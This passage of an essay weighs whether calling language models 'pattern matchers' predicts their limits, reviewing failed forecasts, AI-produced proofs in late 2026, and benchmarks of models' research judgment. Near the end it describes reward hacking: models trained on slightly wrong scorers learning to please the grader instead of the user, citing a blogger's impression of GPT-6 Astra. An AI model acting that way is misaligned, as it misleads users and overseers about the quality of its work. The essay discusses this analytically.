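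The benefit of practising combinations seems to carry over to somewhat larger models and less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) used RL to train models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that the second required the answer to the first, and then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69%, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A model with 30 billion weights, which is still small next to DeepSeek-V3, scored 78%, compared with 58%.

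Artificial tasks are also easier in some ways, because their steps are few and clearly separate, and a program can check every answer. A mathematical proof, by contrast, may need a lemma that nobody has listed as a skill. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since real problems seldom divide so neatly into parts.

The strictest of these tests would also be hard to repeat at full scale. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses Yuan's functions to build test problems that combine them in patterns found in neither the supervised examples nor the RL problems. That is easy to guarantee with two dozen invented functions, but a developer who searched a commercial model's training text for the same pattern could miss a version in different words.

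## What the label predicts about the limits of models

Many people who call language models pattern matchers care less about how the models work than about what they will never do. To predict such a limit from the label, a critic needs a sense of "pattern matching" narrow enough to rule out some task. For example, a model that only recalls answers (sense 2) can't solve a problem that nobody has solved. The critic also needs a reason to think later models will work the same way, because "never" includes models that nobody has trained yet.

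### Forecasts with dates

In 2000, a group of mathematicians announced million-dollar prizes for seven unsolved problems, and Alain Connes, a member of the group, said the problems were completely inaccessible to computers. His forecast was about computers in general rather than pattern matching, but it had the same form and an unusually clear test. It held until early September 2026, when, according to Infobae's *El avance matemático de la IA empuja a la ciencia* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours.

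Other forecasts failed sooner. According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, some researchers argued as late as 2020 that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Small models now subtract three-digit numbers without writing down any steps.

The 2024 post suggested, more cautiously, that language models "may be fundamentally incapable of fully general reasoning", meaning careful step-by-step thinking in new situations. One test it named was block world, a set of puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Models did badly on these, and even the largest scored almost nothing when researchers disguised the puzzles with odd words. Another was ARC, a set of visual puzzles from the researcher François Chollet. According to the post, Chollet believed that models only seem to reason because they have seen so many problems to match against, and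 that larger versions would never do the work of AI researchers.

The post's author was unsure and gave odds:

- 75% that models would keep improving on both tests as they grew.
- 10% that a language model alone would reach 85% on ARC before systems that combined one with other tools.
- 60% that the next generation of models could reach 85% with the help of a simple program, and 75% for the generation after that, which the post called GPT-6 and Claude 5.
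- 65% that the same approach would eventually produce original AI research.

Within months, o1-preview did much better on both the plain and disguised versions of block world, and the author added a note that this should move readers significantly towards believing that language models can reason generally. In a footnote to the original post, the author had dismissed reinforcement learning on human preferences as unlikely to help with basic reasoning problems. OpenAI had trained o1-preview with a different kind of reinforcement learning, so the forecast was wrong partly because the training changed.

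ARC's third version requires models to explore unfamiliar games and work out the rules and goals without instructions. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 2024 odds referred to different puzzles, so these scores don't settle those bets. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only handle problems like those they have already seen.

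Some forecasts can't be scored at all. In January 2026, El País' *Repensando las matemáticas en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) described machine-learning systems as doing arithmetic by simple correlation and failing grotesquely outside the territory they had learned. It gave no way of telling where that territory ends. (The same article expected the systems to improve quickly and left their limits open, so it wasn't predicting "never".)

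A forecaster can also explain away a failed prediction. A commenter on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter reported that ChatGPT now passed one of Marcus's old tests, a passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks with a misleading sentence at the end. Marcus replied that the book containing the example was probably in the training data by now. The commenter called this an all-purpose explanation for any success, but it would be one only if nobody tested it. Marcus was suggesting that ChatGPT had recalled the example, and anyone can test that by writing a new passage with the same structure but different names and numbers, as Apple researchers did with school mathematics problems.

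### A counterexample in five pages

The mathematics of late 2026 is a harder test, because nobody had the answers beforehand. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about infinite lists of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. An operator is a rule that turns every such list into another and respects addition and scaling. It is bounded if it never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor.

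The shift, for example, moves every number one place to the right and puts a 0 in front, so (5, 2, 1, …) becomes (0, 5, 2, 1, …). If a list already starts with 0, the shifted list does too. The lists that start with 0 therefore form an invariant subspace, a smaller space that the operator never leads out of. The problem asks whether every bounded operator has one, apart from the list of all zeros and the whole space. (The subspace also has to be closed, which means that if its lists get closer and closer to some list, that list belongs to it too.)

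If an operator had no such subspace, we could start from any list except all zeros, apply the operator repeatedly, and add up multiples of the results to get as close as we liked to any other list. The shift can't do this, because every list we build from one that starts with 0 also starts with 0, so we never get close to a list that starts with 5.

Every operator on a complex space with finitely many dimensions has an invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) traces the infinite case back to 1954, when Aronszajn and Smith proved that every operator in an important class has one. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without invariant subspaces in more general spaces that lack a notion of angle. The question stayed open for the lists described here. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo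 announced a proof in 2013 that every operator on those lists has an invariant subspace, but withdrew it after a gap was found. Enflo posted a paper in 2023 with the same conclusion.

The answer is no. Claude built a bounded operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler operators, each of which extends a finite block that turns every list into zeros if applied enough times. Claude then proved by contradiction that the bounded operator has no invariant subspace of this kind.

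The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt this version and that three separate proof checkers accepted it. A computer can't tell whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, so the auditors also checked the definitions. When they deleted the word "closed" from the statement, the proof failed, as it should, because without that condition every operator has an invariant subspace.

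### How fast anyone can multiply matrices

A week earlier, OpenAI had published an AI-generated proof about multiplying n-by-n matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ operations, an exponent of 3. The product has n² entries, so no method can have an exponent below 2. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and others had lowered it to 2.371 by 2024.

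| | Exponent | If n doubles, the work grows |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| Exact limit, according to OpenAI's November 2026 paper | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| Smallest value thought possible | 2 | 4 times |

In October, OpenAI's model found methods for matrix multiplication with exponents as close as anyone likes to 9/4, or 2.25. The November paper gives a proof that no method can go below 9/4, and OpenAI published a Lean version for methods that don't use division. Unlike a faster method, a limit applies to every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes the proof as starting from an unrelated task, checking lists for repeated items. If matrix multiplication had an exponent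 below 9/4, many networks for checking lists could be combined into a single network too small to do the checking, so the exponent can't be below 9/4.

### Which senses survive

Both results show that these models can do more than recall, since there was no stored answer to either problem and the existing text favored the opposite answers. Text about invariant subspaces included two announcements that the answer was yes, and a well-known conjecture put the matrix multiplication exponent at 2.

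The parts of a proof may still come from recall. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October, and it had its proof nine days later. The OpenAI result had the more modest aim of ruling out only hyperinvariant subspaces, which are those preserved by every operator that commutes with the given one. (Two operators commute if the order in which we apply them makes no difference.)

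OpenAI's construction kept its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. Any such projection, apart from the two trivial ones, creates an invariant subspace, so Claude had to replace this part. It linked copies of one block through small disturbances instead, which made the theorem possible. This change isn't substitution (sense 4) in the exact sense, which requires the exchanged parts to always give the same result, because the old and new parts serve different purposes. Still, nobody can calculate a large model's coverage for a problem like this.

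Surface cues (sense 3) may well have suggested what to try, but they don't explain why every step in the finished proofs is valid. The proofs aren't evidence against learned statistics (sense 5), because any result would be compatible with that sense. We also can't tell from these two proofs how much reinforcement learning contributed, because nobody gave the same problems to the base models.

### What sceptics can still say

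Proofs suit error-prone models unusually well because a model can try thousands of ideas and a checker can throw out the bad ones. The extreme case is the Jacobian conjecture, which was disproved in July 2026. It said that if a function built from polynomials moves points around without ever flattening or folding space locally, in a precise sense, then another polynomial function can undo it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a function in more than two dimensions that meets the condition but can't be undone. Decades of work had failed to produce the formula, which fits in a single social media post and takes only routine algebra to check.

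This reply is right about where to expect success first, but it doesn't show that the success came from blind search, since a checker can only pick from what the model proposes. The matrix result is also an argument about all algorithms, so there was no short formula to find by chance.

Other mathematicians object that the results only combine known pieces. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, an expert on the Navier–Stokes problem, compared OpenAI's 166-page solution to Frankenstein's monster, stitched together from parts of existing research. La Nación's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* reports that Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University was astonished by the solution but pointed out that the model had followed a route others had been developing for years, and that Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford saw no creative leap. Infobae reports the same complaint about the 719 papers OpenAI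 released on 6 October, with solutions to at least 372 more open problems.

They may be right about those papers, and Claude's debt to the October construction fits the description too. But the forecast has changed from "it will never solve an open problem" to "it will solve open problems without new ideas". The new version needs a test that someone states in advance, because nearly every human proof also builds on earlier ones. The later matrix paper is also an awkward example for it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove an exponent above 2 at all. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, then found that the proof also shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats grows faster than the list itself. Researchers had been trying to prove a result of this kind since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced this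 second result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed its significance, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

The most serious reply is that the models remain very uneven. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of working independently.

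*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who don't agree much with each other either. Before they discussed the proposals in pairs, they agreed 53% of the time. The 77% figure includes only judgments that researchers were confident about after discussion, on pairs with a clear gap in scores. A reader of *TASTE* also objects in a comment that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used very little text to think and couldn't search the web. Both the people and the model might do better with more time.

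But there is other evidence of weak judgment. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models with ordinary instructions approved about 65% of research proposals that experts considered unsound. Harsher instructions made them catch about 85% of the unsound ones, but their overall score rose only from 49% to 57%, so they must have also rejected many more good proposals. The instructions mostly made the models stricter and did much less to improve their ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found a similar contrast in everyday use of GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted.

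### Predicting where a model will fail

"It's only pattern matching" fits the theorem and the poor score on TASTE equally well, so it doesn't help us guess what comes next. Four other predictors do better because we can use each one to predict where the failures should be.

| Predictor | Where to expect failures | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by training data | Inputs that no chain of swaps can reach from the training examples | Reliable success on such inputs |
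| Probability of the answer | Problems with surprising answers, where errors lean towards the expected one | Equal accuracy on expected and surprising answers |
| Number of steps | Long tasks, with accuracy falling steadily as they get longer | Equal accuracy at every length |
| Whether a program can compute a reward | Tasks that nobody can score automatically | Equally large gains from RL on those tasks |

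Coverage makes the sharpest prediction and suggests a remedy, adding examples from the missing region. It works well for small models with known training data. For large ones, it easily turns into Marcus's reply, because one can always say that something similar must have been in the data. The safest way to test it is with a type of problem invented after the model's training has ended. GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games count somewhat against coverage, unless OpenAI had trained the model on games much like them. Testing it on new games with a different kind of rule would help to decide between these explanations.

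The probability of an answer predicts both where models make mistakes and which way they err. It explained why GPT-4 decoded ciphers into sensible English that wasn't the message. If probability alone determined what models answer in 2026, though, they should have "proved" the expected answers to open problems, such as that every operator has an invariant subspace and that the matrix multiplication exponent is 2. A checker may explain why they didn't, since it rejects a wrong proof however natural it reads. If so, models should favour the expected answer most in work that nobody checks, such as an opinion on whether a research plan is sound.

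Counting steps gives a limit that moves. In the 2024 post, two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, argue that a model with a 5% failure rate will usually fail at a task that takes 15 correct steps. With independent, uncorrected errors, it would succeed 46% of the time. The number of steps at which such a model succeeds half the time is

$$n_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)}\approx\frac{0.69}{e}$$

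where e is the chance of an error at each step and ln is the natural logarithm. For error rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, it comes to about 14, 69 and 693 steps. So a task that looks permanently out of reach may need only a tenfold cut in the error rate. "It will never do X" is the wrong kind of forecast if length is the only obstacle. But length clearly isn't the obstacle in TASTE, where the answer is a single choice between two proposals.

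Whether a program can compute the reward is the best predictor of that gap. Claude's theorem was very hard for people, but a program can check every line of it. Experienced people can choose between two research plans in minutes, but nobody knows which plan was better until someone has carried it out, and perhaps not even then. If models failed at the tasks people find hardest, we would expect the opposite results. ARC also fits, because the software can score every game automatically.

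The same predictor also suggests how a model will fail. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so if the scoring is slightly wrong, the model should learn to satisfy the scorer instead of the user. Thezvi's impression is that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. That is one blogger's judgment, but it describes the kind of error we would expect from this predictor.

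The boundary can also move. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul argues that AI should do the parts of safety research that produce an easily checked number, and people should decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are hard to reduce to such a number, such as whether a safety method will still work on smarter models. But TASTE already turns one kind of judgment into a score. If a developer trained a model on thousands of comparisons like those in TASTE, the model should quickly come to agree with researchers more often. It should improve more slowly at picking the projects that later succeed, because the reward would still depend on what researchers had preferred.
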